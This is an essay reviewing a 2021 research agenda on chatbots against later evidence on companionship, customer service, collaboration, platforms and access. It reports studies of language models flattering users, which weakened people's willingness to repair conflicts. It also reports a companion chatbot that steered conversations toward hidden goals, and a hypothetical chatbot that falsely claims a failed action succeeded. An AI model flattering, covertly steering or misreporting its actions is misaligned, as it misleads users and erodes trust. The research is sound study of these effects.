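# "Future Directions for Chatbot Research": the 2021 research agenda by Asbjørn Følstad and co-authors

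## What the paper is and how it was written

In *Future directions for chatbot research*, Følstad, Araujo and colleagues (2021) proposed twelve lines of research on chatbots. The lead author, Asbjørn Følstad, works at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. His fourteen co-authors worked at institutions in Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Greece, Germany, France and Italy. The journal *Computing* received the manuscript on 3 September 2020, accepted it on 15 September 2021 and published it on 19 October 2021, thirteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

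"Future Directions for Chatbot Research" is a five-year research agenda in which chatbot researchers set out what they do not yet know and should find out next. It reports no experiment. The authors drew the agenda from CONVERSATIONS, a yearly workshop on chatbot research that began in 2017, and arranged it under six topics with two directions each. For each topic, they review existing research, name the gaps, and then propose the directions.

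| Topic | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Users and implications | Emerging chatbot user groups and behaviours | Social implications of chatbots |
| User experience and design | Design for improving user experience | Modelling and evaluating user experience |
| Frameworks and platforms | Interpretation capabilities and context understanding | Emerging techniques for design and testing |
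| Chatbots for collaboration | Modelling human–chatbot collaboration | Empirical investigations of that collaboration |
| Democratizing chatbots | Chatbots for social good | Inclusive design with and for diverse user groups |
| Ethics and privacy | Understanding chatbot ethics and privacy | Ethics by design |

### What counts as a chatbot

Følstad and colleagues define a chatbot as any conversational agent "providing access to information and services" through dialogue in ordinary language. The definition applies however the program works, whether the user types or speaks, and whether or not the conversation has a practical purpose.

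Other researchers define "chatbot" more narrowly. Some use the word only for agents that work in text. Others, including Jurafsky and Martin, use it only for programs that make small talk, not those that complete tasks. Cohen (2018), in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research*, uses it mainly for neural networks that learn to converse from large collections of human dialogue. There were also plenty of alternative names. Følstad, Grudin and Monroy-Hernández (2019), in *Conversational agents acting on the wave of research and development*, mention intelligent assistants, social bots, virtual companions and non-human players, "and so on".

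A customer-service bot might exchange a few pleasantries before it traces a parcel. Under the small-talk definition, it is a chatbot only during the pleasantries. The broad definition used by Følstad and colleagues covers the whole exchange, and they defend it with nearly this case, since social responses matter in customer service too. Their definition also includes voice assistants such as Alexa, which a text-only definition would exclude. Including them seems right, because the same agent may take both speech and typing.

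An AI agent that acts for its user is harder to classify. Suppose someone asks such an agent, in one sentence, to rebook a cancelled trip, and it works through airline websites for half an hour before it reports back. The agent technically meets the definition of a chatbot, because the request and the report are in everyday language and the user obtains a service. But "providing access" suggests that the conversation lets the user reach a service that already exists, whereas here most of what matters, including most of what can go wrong, happens while no conversation is going on. An agent that takes its orders from another program and never addresses a person falls outside the definition altogether. The workshop's organisers later widened their own wording, and their 2023 call on the conference site EasyChair lists "large language model applications" alongside chatbots.

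The definition still applies after the change in technology because it never mentioned a specific technology. The chatbots of 2021 were built in several ways, two of which matter most for reading the agenda. To build an intent-based chatbot, a developer lists things users might want (trace a parcel, change an address), collects example messages for each, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier picks the likeliest intent for each incoming message, and the program returns the response that someone prepared for it. If the task needs details, such as a date or a number of guests, the program asks for whatever is missing, which engineers call slot filling. The operator knows in advance what the chatbot can say, but the chatbot is rigid. In Cohen's example, a system that asks what time the user wants to eat can handle "7pm" but typically not "not before 7pm".

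A generative chatbot composes its replies with a language model instead of relying on a list of intents, so it can respond to anything, but nobody has checked its replies beforehand. Cohen quotes one from 2015 that said it was a lawyer and then, when the user rephrased the question, said it was a doctor. When the agenda was written, customer-service chatbots typically used intents, and generative chatbots were still mainly a research topic, though Følstad and colleagues singled out Google's Meena and Facebook's Blender for coming close to human level in open conversation. Today's large language models are generative, so a reader of the agenda has to separate the problems specific to intent-based chatbots from those that apply to chatbots in general.

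### Why write an agenda at all

Følstad and his co-authors argue, roughly, that chatbot research is scattered across disciplines, so studies do not build on one another. Because no single researcher or community can set common directions, they think active researchers from several disciplines should work them out together. They consider this better suited to a fast-moving field than a systematic literature review, though every step of their argument is open to challenge.

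Chatbot research was clearly scattered. Følstad and colleagues count informatics, marketing, linguistics, psychology and design among the fields involved, and note that findings appear in a wide range of journals and conferences. This may not be a problem, since Eskenazi and Zhao (2020), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop, Toward User-Oriented Agents*, describe a healthy research community as one with diverse directions and methods. Følstad and colleagues partly agree. They expect fragmentation in a field that grows this quickly and argue only that it is now time to set common directions, though they don't explain how one would know when that time has come.

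The evidence that the studies fail to build on one another is weaker than it could be. Følstad and colleagues offer no citation analysis, which might show, for example, whether marketing researchers read the engineers, and they cite reviews that pull together the work on health, office work and user experience. They answer that each review covers one domain or one aspect, which is fair. They give better support elsewhere in the paper, where they observe that researchers lack common definitions, metrics and validated scales for key parts of evaluation. Two studies that set out to measure the same quality may therefore be measuring different things. But if that is the problem, a list of topics is an odd remedy. Eskenazi and Zhao argue that a field takes its direction from its data sets, its metrics and its shared tasks, which are competitions where many teams attempt the same problem. Følstad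 and colleagues do ask for common measures, but as part of one direction among twelve.

Cohen wrote a roadmap on his own, drawing on forty years of dialogue research, and called it "unapologetically opinionated". His thesis is sharper than a committee would probably have accepted. He argued that neural chatbots imitate a dialogue without participating in one, because they have no intentions and make no plans to achieve them, and that researchers should therefore build systems that plan and that work out what their users are planning. Readers can dispute and test that argument more easily than they can a topic heading. However, a direction that one person proposes is not a common direction until others take it up, which counts in favour of the group agenda in "Future Directions for Chatbot Research".

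Their own list also comes from one community, CONVERSATIONS, and other groups were separately trying to unify overlapping fields. Anand, Hagen and colleagues (2020) report that 44 researchers discussed a research agenda for conversational search at a Dagstuhl seminar on 10–15 November 2019, the week before that year's CONVERSATIONS meeting. The organisers of *CUI@CSCW* (2020), a workshop on conversational user interfaces, also set out to establish a cohesive community and research agenda. Følstad and colleagues acknowledge that the search for directions is a continuing process across communities, and they offer their paper as a basis for wider discussion.

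Følstad and his co-authors chose deliberation over a systematic review because, they say, active researchers keep up with a quickly changing field and a group brings in several perspectives at once. A systematic review has advantages that a discussion lacks: its authors state how they searched and what they left out, and someone else can repeat the exercise. Nor was deliberation quick in this case. The groups that worked out the directions met in November 2019, and the paper came out twenty-three months later. They did use that time to take in newer material, such as a 2021 critique of large language models and the European Union's proposed AI Act. They admit that they may have missed topics and relevant research, and they want the list updated regularly. But they did not compare their results with those of a review, so their claim that deliberation was more effective remains an assertion.

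### From four clusters to six topics

At the first workshop, in 2017, about half of the 30 participants identified research challenges and sorted them into clusters. The call for the 2018 workshop, in AoIR's *WORKSHOPS AT INSCI'2018*, lists four clusters: democratizing chatbots, user experience, context awareness and natural language capabilities. The 2019 call, in ISPR's *Call*, lists seven. The organisers had added the place of chatbots in people's communication, chatbots in networks of humans and agents, and ethics.

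When the participants met in Amsterdam that November, the seven topics had become six. Context awareness and natural language had both become part of frameworks and platforms. The focus had also shifted from building chatbots towards using and living with them. Half of the original clusters were about what the technology can do, compared with one of the six topics in the final agenda.

About half of the 50 participants took part in the 2019 discussions, which were held in two sessions over two days. In the first session, each group took one topic and described the state of the art, the main challenges and the future directions, with the next five years in mind. In the second, the groups presented their results for everyone to discuss. The six groups averaged about four people each, so each pair of directions probably began with only a few people.

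Six of the agenda's fifteen authors had organised the 2019 workshop, and eight more had papers in its proceedings, *Chatbot Research and Design* (Følstad, Araujo and colleagues, 2020). The volume has 18 papers, with sections on users, user experience and collaboration. It has no sections on platforms, access or ethics, although single papers deal with privacy, gender bias and web browsing for visually impaired people. The groups therefore had less new work from the workshop to draw on for platforms, access and ethics.

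The 2020 workshop was much larger and the most international of the four meetings, with about 150 registered participants from more than 30 countries, but it had the least influence on the choice of topics. ISPR's *Call* (2020), posted in April, already lists the six topics in almost their final wording. The authors submitted the manuscript in September, and the workshop took place online in November. They say that they took its papers and discussions into account, but these can only have affected the revision.

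Følstad and colleagues report neither a ranking of the directions nor a measure of agreement, so a reader cannot tell whether a proposal had the support of a whole group or of one persistent participant. A Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds, would have recorded both the ranking and the level of agreement. Every topic has exactly two directions, which seems to reflect a chosen format more than a finding. Under ethics and privacy, the authors say that other directions might be "equally relevant".

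They also set no criteria for success. This omission may have seemed small in 2021, but it matters more now that the five years are up. Researchers can publish hundreds of studies on the social implications of chatbots without anyone being able to tell whether the direction has been fully met, partly met, or not met at all.

### A mainly European list

The discussions involved mainly researchers from European organisations, which the authors single out as a limitation. They still assume that the directions have "broad international relevance", and invite others to test this.

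Eskenazi and Zhao's report provides a rough check on the agenda. It describes a meeting in Pittsburgh on 24 and 25 October 2019, less than a month before the Amsterdam meeting, where 27 participants set out to define future directions for research on what they called intelligent agents. The US National Science Foundation funded the meeting. The participants chose seven areas: applications, the changing relation between user and agent, infrastructure, agents as "good actors", multimodal and situated interaction, flexible dialogue management, and learning from little data. Six themes applied across these areas, including multidisciplinary teams, shared tasks, and ethics and privacy.

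Much of this matches the agenda. Eskenazi and Zhao complain that researchers judge an agent by its output and neglect what the user got from the conversation, which is close to the agenda's case for user-centred evaluation. Both groups want chatbots that take account of context and can work with several people at once. Both also worry about users whom the technology serves badly. The Pittsburgh report mentions children and people with strong accents, whose speech the software often fails to recognise.

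The Pittsburgh participants gave one area to agents that read faces and gestures and handle physical objects, and another to building systems when training data are scarce. Neither is among the agenda's twelve directions. The Pittsburgh list has no area for the effects of chatbots on organisations and society, which the agenda does cover. Both ask for easier tools, but Eskenazi and Zhao want plug-and-play systems so that new researchers can join the field, while Følstad and colleagues want people without programming skills to be able to build chatbots.

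The American report, written for a funder, also makes more specific recommendations, and one could check in a given year whether they had been followed. Under these recommendations, every research proposal should raise and address at least one ethical issue, every grant that releases data should supply a data sheet, and an agent should pass something like a driving test before anyone deploys it.

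Eskenazi and Zhao expected academic research to produce reliable neural systems that industry would then adopt. Følstad and colleagues, relying on an earlier review, instead described chatbot research as following industry. Their description has held up better, since ChatGPT came from a company and most of the academic work on it came afterwards.

The overlap gives the authors' assumption some support, because the core of the list does not seem peculiar to Europe. But this is a weak test. Five of the contributors to the Pittsburgh report worked for European universities or companies. Most of the rest specialized in speech and language technology, so the differences may reflect discipline more than geography. Only one contributor came from an Asian university and none came from an African or Latin American one, so the assumption remains untested for most of the world's users.

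## Proposals on users, user experience and collaboration

Three of the agenda's six topics are mainly about people: who uses chatbots and how this affects them, how users experience the conversation, and how people share work with a chatbot. These questions depend little on how a chatbot works inside, so they have mostly held up better than the technical ones since large language models arrived, although some of their assumptions now look dated.

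### Users and implications

This topic covers who uses chatbots, why, in what circumstances, and with what consequences for individuals, groups, organisations and society. In 2021 Følstad and colleagues considered individual users fairly well understood. They cited an estimate that more than half of US and German consumers had used a chatbot by 2019, as well as studies of long-term use of therapy and social chatbots. They found much less research on chatbots' effects on society, perhaps because people expected most of those effects to come later.

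The first direction Følstad and his co-authors propose is to study particular groups of chatbot users, especially children, older people and users with special needs, instead of users in general. They also ask whether people's social and demographic background affects how much they use chatbots. Their second direction is to study the social implications of chatbots, including the unintended ones.

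Age makes a difference, at least for personal conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship. The odds of using AI for these purposes fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 65-year-old would have roughly half the odds of a 25-year-old.

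The figures for teenagers are much less clear. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of US teens use AI companions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third of US teens had "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) puts the share who turn to chatbots for personal support at 12%. All three figures could be right, because trying a companion app once is very different from relying on it for support, but they leave the number of teenagers at risk very uncertain.

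We can learn little about children from the large experiments either, because they mostly recruited adults of around 40. Some researchers have warned about the risks to children anyway. Forskning.no's *For noen blir KI en bestevenn eller kjæreste. Forskere advarer* (2026), an article that the University of Oslo produced and paid for, describes Marita Skjuve's interviews with 50 people who had grown close to the companion chatbot Replika. Skjuve was surprised by how real the relationship felt to them. The article advises children and young people to stay well away from services built for close relationships. That may be sensible, but everyone Skjuve interviewed had already formed such a relationship, so the interviews cannot show how often these relationships develop or do harm.

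### Companionship

Følstad and colleagues asked how the companionship of social chatbots would influence "users' social lives and desires". Researchers have since run several randomised trials on this, and the answer seems to be different for social lives than for desires.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting scores.

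This does not show that chatbots make people lonely, because the researchers did not assign anyone to chat for longer. Someone who is having a lonely month may well talk to a chatbot more, and starting scores cannot rule that out. The randomised comparisons gave small and mixed results. For example, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users, but the advantage faded with heavy use. Average loneliness and socialising both fell a little over the month. Since every participant had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues concede that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

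*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that did have a comparison group without a chatbot. In it, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or to relationships with other people, and the word games were more habit-forming. But a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

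Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot rather than the amount of use. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. Here the trait was seeking a relationship with the user, through things like humour, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the person. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm. The 2,028 adults from their survey then each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

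Over four weeks, people who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones, and wanted future AI companionship more, each by about six points on a 100-point scale. The two groups had no detectable difference in emotional or social health. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

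Four weeks may be too short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. Without random assignment, they also cannot rule out that people withdrew from others first and then turned to the chatbot.

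### Spillover

Følstad and co-authors also asked whether people who get used to ordering Alexa and Siri about will start to speak that way to partners and colleagues. BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) had already reported that two researchers surveyed and observed 274 people and found no sign that digital assistants made adults ruder to other people.

*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* distinguishes two possible effects of shouting at a chatbot: relief, which leaves a person calmer with others, and practice, which makes shouting a habit. It judges that the evidence favours practice. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* treats the effect on real-life behaviour as unclear. Much depends on whether people treat a talking machine as a social partner or more like any other machine that frustrates them.

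Later experiments did find some spillover. In two preregistered studies with 1,261 participants, *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024) found that people evaluated others more harshly after interacting with an AI than with a partner they believed was human. This doesn't settle whether a habit carried over. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* points out that people might repeat behaviour they have just practised or encountered, or that contact with any bot, however pleasant, might leave them less empathetic. To separate these explanations, researchers need to pair each participant with a cooperative or uncooperative partner, either human or artificial, and then pair everyone with a new human partner.

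The best evidence that chatbots affect how people treat one another comes from research on flattery, which the agenda did not mention. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided either with them or with the commenters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Flattery reduced willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes, and by 10% in the real ones.

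The 10% figure is probably the best guide to ordinary life. The imagined disputes compared flattery with criticism, so some of the gap may come from criticism prompting people to apologise. All three figures also measure what people said they were willing to do, not what they did.

Ibrahim and colleagues used a more neutral comparison, a chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their longest experiment, with 1,364 people, some discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks, and the rest had no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 participants, a single flattering conversation did not make people blame the other party more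 or consider that person's perspective less, which makes it less likely that flattery simply turns people against each other. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery raises the standard by which people judge their friends, because a chatbot understands them, or seems to, without any effort on their part.

Følstad and colleagues were therefore right to ask about spillover, but they were thinking of what users say to a chatbot. With generative chatbots, the chatbot's replies may matter more, because they can include judgments about users' personal lives, such as who was at fault in a family argument. An assistant that sets timers has few opportunities to make such judgments.

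### User experience and design

The second topic is how people perceive and respond to chatbots, and how designers can improve their experience through layout, wording and the way the conversation works. Følstad and colleagues separate pragmatic experience, or getting something done, from hedonic experience, or enjoyment and engagement. For example, a chatbot fails pragmatically if it cannot find a parcel, and hedonically if it finds the parcel but is so tedious that people don't want to talk to it again.

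By 2021, researchers had learned a good deal about separate aspects of user experience, such as trust, human likeness and perceived social support, but they did not know how to combine these findings into chatbots that people consistently liked. The first direction under this topic is therefore to turn research into guidelines that improve commercial chatbots.

Chatbots still need much improvement in customer service, their most familiar commercial use. In *Forbrukerrådet vil lovfeste retten til å snakke med et menneske*, an announcement from the Norwegian Consumer Council, Kaldestad (2026) reports that only 4% of consumers want to get help through a chatbot or AI chat, and that the telephone remains the favourite. Yet 57% of the businesses the council sampled offer a chatbot. The council's report draws on answers from 2,040 Norwegians in spring 2026, according to kode24's *Bare 4 prosent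 vil snakke med chatbot på kundeservice* (2026).

The 4% measures what people prefer rather than how well chatbots work. Someone who prefers the telephone may still be glad of a chatbot at midnight. The council is also campaigning for a legal right to reach a human. Because the figure combines chatbots and AI chat, it cannot show whether customers prefer generative chatbots to intent-based ones.

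A Dutch poll comes closer to measuring pragmatic failure. Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026) reports that the consumer association Consumentenbond surveyed more than 10,000 people, and that seven in ten of those who had used a chatbot got no answer to their question. Respondents complained of standard replies and chatbots that did not understand them, much the same problems Følstad and colleagues described five years earlier. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower failure rate would be poor.

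The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows why it helps to distinguish the two kinds of experience. In the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was four points. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold chatbots at any stage. A company that tested a warm chatbot in a single session would conclude that it had greatly improved the user experience, although the improvement was only in the hedonic part and mostly lasted a few weeks.

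This also complicates the agenda's view of hedonic failure. Følstad and colleagues worried about chatbots that "fail to engage users over time", which was reasonable when most people gave up on chatbots quickly. But the warm chatbots strengthened people's attachment even as they became less enjoyable, with no measurable benefit to health. A designer who counts only how often people return would see this as success. Elsewhere under the same topic, Følstad and colleagues suggested the better test of whether chatbots are "actually beneficial".

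### The call for shared measures

The second direction under user experience is to agree on definitions and standard measurements, so that researchers can compare studies, combine their results and track progress over time. Følstad and colleagues did not want such standards to discourage new theories and methods.

For example, suppose two studies measure "trust", one by asking users whether they believe a chatbot's answers and the other by asking whether they would tell it a secret. A friendlier voice might make users more willing to share secrets without making them more likely to believe the answers. A reviewer who averaged the two results would conclude that a friendly voice raises trust moderately, which neither study found. Converting both results to the same numerical scale would not help, because the studies measured different things.

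This problem occurs in the companionship trials. Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations left people less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than free conversations did, while Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations made people rely on it more than political ones did. It is unclear from the two papers whether these apparently conflicting findings disagree, because the studies used different comparison conversations and different measures. Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, while the reliance score used by Kirk and colleagues covered wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on its advice.

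Both teams did use the same eight-item loneliness scale, which psychologists developed long before these chatbots existed. In this case, researchers converged more easily when they could borrow a measure from an older field, as Følstad and colleagues recommended. Researchers have also built instruments for artificial agents, including the Chatbot Usability Scale and the Artificial Social Agent questionnaire. The two trials used neither for their main outcomes, though a usability scale isn't designed to measure loneliness.

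Even a perfect trust scale would need careful interpretation, because a higher score is good only if the chatbot deserves the trust. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the flattering chatbots more and rated their answers as better, even though those answers made them less willing to mend a quarrel.

### Chatbots for collaboration

Følstad and colleagues define this topic as the study of chatbots in networks larger than one person and one chatbot. Most research at the time concerned such pairs, and they expected bigger groups to become more important. They list three types of collaboration:

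- One person works with one chatbot, for example as a learning partner or to analyse something.
- A chatbot supports people who are working together, for example by taking notes or keeping track of tasks.
- A chatbot works with other services, such as a website's software or another chatbot.

The one-to-one type does not fit the agenda's definition, and including it makes the topic very broad, since almost any useful conversation with a chatbot could count. The types also overlap more than they used to. For example, an AI agent that rebooks a trip both helps one person and works with other software.

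Their most concrete example is the humbot, Grudin and Jacques's word for a team in which a chatbot answers customers first and passes the cases it cannot handle to a person. Such a team should handle difficult questions better than a chatbot alone and more efficiently than people alone. For this to work, the chatbot has to hand over the conversation at the right moment. The person who takes over also has to know what has already happened, which Følstad and colleagues call situation awareness, so that the customer does not have to start again.

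The hand-over often fails. Hart van Nederland reports that Dutch customers whose questions a chatbot had not answered often found it difficult or even impossible to reach an employee. Kaldestad reports that in the Norwegian survey, 52% said it is often hard to get help when something goes wrong, and 22% of those who met obstacles gave up on their case, though chatbots were not the only obstacle. These results do not refute the idea of the humbot, which requires a reachable person, but they suggest that the difficulty lies partly in incentives. A hand-over takes up the company's staff time, but the customer bears the consequences when it fails, and Norwegians already spend an average of 4.6 hours on a complaint. Følstad and colleagues mention incentive structures only in passing, as something to investigate.

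Kaldestad describes an electricity supplier, Gudbrandsdal Energi, that adopted a chatbot early and then removed it. Its manager says that many problems are solved faster when customers talk to a person who can take responsibility. This is one manager's opinion, but it conflicts with the claim that a humbot is more efficient than people alone.

Lawmakers have started to require hand-over to a human agent. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, Californians can demand a human customer service agent, and the company must provide one within 15 minutes or by appointment within one business day. The deadline alone does not give the agent situation awareness.

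### Assistant or partner?

Følstad and colleagues left open whether a chatbot should assist or be an equal partner, wait for instructions or take the initiative, and defer to people or take charge. They thought researchers lacked models of collaboration with chatbots, and they made building such models their first direction. Their second was to run experiments and case studies once those models existed.

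In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) offer a model of who controls a conversation. For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion chatbot called Day, which had conversational goals that they did not know about at first. The researchers later interviewed them and revealed its strategies. They found that control shifted from one message to the next. A participant might hint at a topic, Day might pursue it, and the participant might then refuse to go further. Some people felt pushed when Day kept asking about feelings, and felt that it was taking over when it said it was bored and changed the subject.

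The resulting framework describes whether the person, the AI or both together do each of four things: form an intention, carry it out, adapt to the response and set limits. This improves on the agenda's either-or questions, because a chatbot can take the initiative on a topic while the person still sets the limits. But the framework is based on 22 people using a companion chatbot with no task to complete. It can describe who controls the conversation, but not which arrangement would get a customer's refund paid or a team's report written sooner.

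Other researchers have run experiments relevant to roles without first developing a model. Kirk and colleagues found that making a chatbot warmer moved people's view of it about 14 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although most still saw it as more of a tool, and the friendlier chatbot was no more helpful. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. These experiments all paired one person with one chatbot, so they don't show how a chatbot should behave in the larger groups that the topic was meant to cover.

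## Proposals on platforms, access, ethics and privacy

The agenda's other three topics are the software behind chatbots, access to them, and their ethics. The technical proposals are the most dated, because large language models have solved some of the problems they addressed and created new ones. The questions about access and ethics are less dated, though European law now settles one of them.

### Frameworks and platforms

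Følstad and colleagues use this heading for the software with which developers build and run chatbots, including the parts that interpret language, store data and adapt a conversation to the user. Developers in 2021 already had many platforms to choose from, such as Google's DialogFlow and the open-source Rasa. Følstad and his co-authors still saw four challenges:

- **Understanding input.** Chatbots often misread messages, especially in everyday use.
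- **Adapting to the user and the conversation.** A health chatbot, for example, should allow for how much medical language its user understands.
- **Supporting development and testing.** Developers lacked standard tests and easy ways to improve a chatbot already in use.
- **Working with other software.** Chatbots needed to present information that organisations had prepared for other purposes, such as web pages.

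The first proposed direction is to provide more good training data in open repositories, create low-code tools that let subject experts help write a chatbot's content, and improve the handling of context. The second is to build conversational interfaces on top of existing services and to provide design guidelines, preferably inside the platforms.

Følstad and colleagues describe generative models in some detail just before the two directions but don't mention them in either. They report that OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and cost an estimated 12 million dollars to train. They thought, correctly, that opening such models to the public could speed up chatbot development. They also list the main criticisms: social bias, carbon emissions, misuse, the move of AI research into private companies, and the diversion of effort from other research.

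The mismatch is probably due mainly to timing. The workshop groups met about half a year before OpenAI presented GPT-3, so the authors could add the model to their background without rethinking what the groups had proposed. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because they had until September 2021 to revise the paper.

### A message with two requests

Suppose a customer with a coffee subscription asks a shop's chatbot where this month's bag is and whether the shop can send the next one to the office.

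If a customer makes two requests in one message, an intent-based chatbot might score "track a delivery" at 0.6 and "change an address" at 0.3. It acts on the higher-scoring intent, asks for an order number and reports where the bag is. It ignores the address change, so the customer has to ask again. The developer can let the classifier return both intents, but must then decide which to handle first and what to do when one depends on the other. With 40 intents, there are 780 possible pairs. A reply such as "the next one" is neither an order number nor a date, so the chatbot would probably have to ask what the customer means.

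With a language model that can call other software, the developer instead writes short descriptions of a few functions, such as listing a customer's orders, tracking a delivery and changing an address. Given the message and these descriptions, the model outputs the name of a function and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which can then call another. Here the model would list the orders, track this month's bag, change the address for next month's and write one reply about both. If the account contained no office address, it would prompt the customer for one.

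Nobody has to program this combination of requests in advance, so the model eases two of the four challenges, understanding input and working with other software. It also comes close to the conversational interfaces Følstad and colleagues proposed, which would give digital assistants access to services "currently out of their reach". This was their most accurate technical proposal. Today's tool-using agents apply the same idea to longer tasks, though Følstad and colleagues did not discuss the model itself choosing which services to use and in what order.

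Adapting to context is easier too, because the model can take in the earlier conversation and the customer's account, but it still has to select the relevant information. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several new pages on this in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. Under this guidance, the model should use information about a user without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. For example, a customer who once sent coffee to the office may not want every later bag sent there.

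### False answers and testing

The language model can also fail in ways that the intent-based chatbot could not. If the tracking service shows a delay but no new date, the model might still generate a reply that the bag will arrive on Thursday. If the address change fails, the reply might state that it worked. The intent-based chatbot was less useful, but the customer could see that its reply covered only half the message. A false answer from the language model looks the same as a correct one, so the customer may not notice the error until the coffee is delivered to the wrong address.

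The shop can reduce the risk, for example by having its software copy delivery dates directly from the tracking service and show the customer the new address for confirmation before changing anything. Each such safeguard brings back some of the fixed behaviour of the older chatbots.

Testing has also become harder, because nobody can read a generative chatbot's replies before launch. The developer has to run sample conversations and estimate how often it fails. If it gives a seriously false answer in one conversation out of 1,000, a developer who runs 500 test conversations has a 61% chance of seeing no such answer (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 3,000 conversations. At the same failure rate, the chatbot of a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would give about ten seriously false answers daily. These estimates optimistically assume that the test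 conversations resemble real ones.

Large developers have the same problem. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that real use includes unusual cases that appear only at scale, and that no training process can cover everything. It has published test scenarios for its own rules, with a few examples for each. These help outsiders check whether a model follows the Spec, but a coffee shop can't use them to work out how often its chatbot will invent a delivery date.

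Følstad and colleagues named testing among their four challenges, and their summary table includes it in the title of the second direction. In the text, however, they call that direction "design, development, and deployment", and their paragraph on it does not discuss testing. This now looks like the most important omission from the technical proposals. Their request for open training data is also dated, because a shop no longer needs thousands of example messages to teach a chatbot its intents. It could, however, use shared test conversations with known correct outcomes.

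### Access for users

Under "democratizing chatbots", Følstad and colleagues ask how chatbots can make information and services easier to reach, and whether they can narrow digital divides. Chatbots seemed promising because anyone who can hold a conversation can in principle use one. Researchers had suggested chatbots for people with visual impairments, who may find a conversation easier to navigate than a crowded web page, and for young people who want to take part in public debate.

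Følstad and colleagues cite studies in which voice assistants understood some English dialects more easily than others, and in which people with speech impairments found them difficult to use. Another study found gender bias in how designers presented chatbots.

Language models probably help people who type, because they handle unusual spelling and grammar well, but they may do less for people who speak. Many voice systems use a separate program to turn speech into text before passing it to the language model. If that program transcribes a strong accent incorrectly, the model may fluently answer the wrong question. An older chatbot would more often have said that it did not understand, so better language models could make unequal service harder to notice.

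An average completion rate can hide differences between groups of users. A chatbot that completes 95% of all requests might complete 95% for everyone, or 98% for nine-tenths of users and 68% for the remaining tenth. To find out which is true, a developer has to ask people from each group to attempt the same tasks, then report each group's results separately. The agenda's direction on social good calls for "systematic studies" of barriers to chatbot use, but it doesn't include this comparison or specify how large a gap would be acceptable.

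### Access for builders

The other direction under this topic, "Inclusive design with and for diverse user groups", is mostly about people who build chatbots, so its title is slightly misleading. Følstad and colleagues wanted platforms to remove complicated configuration and most or all coding, so that small businesses, researchers and subject experts could make their own chatbots. Many platforms already claimed to offer this in 2021, but the authors knew of no research on whether the platforms were usable or effective.

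Language models have removed much of this barrier. The coffee shop owner can now describe the chatbot in ordinary sentences, give it the price list and returns policy, and ask it to keep its answers short. This goes further than the low-code tools the agenda proposed, because the owner doesn't have to list intents or diagram the conversation. Connecting the chatbot safely to the order system is still harder, because a mistake there can change or reveal customers' data.

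An owner who cannot program may be able to build a chatbot in an afternoon, but is unlikely to run 3,000 test conversations or compare results across dialects. Følstad and colleagues warned in 2021 that simple tools can hide bias in the underlying models, and that their users may not know how to design a good interaction between a person and an AI. They suggested that platforms recommend good practice during design. Now that chatbots are so easy to build, platforms could do more good by running basic tests automatically before they let anyone publish one.

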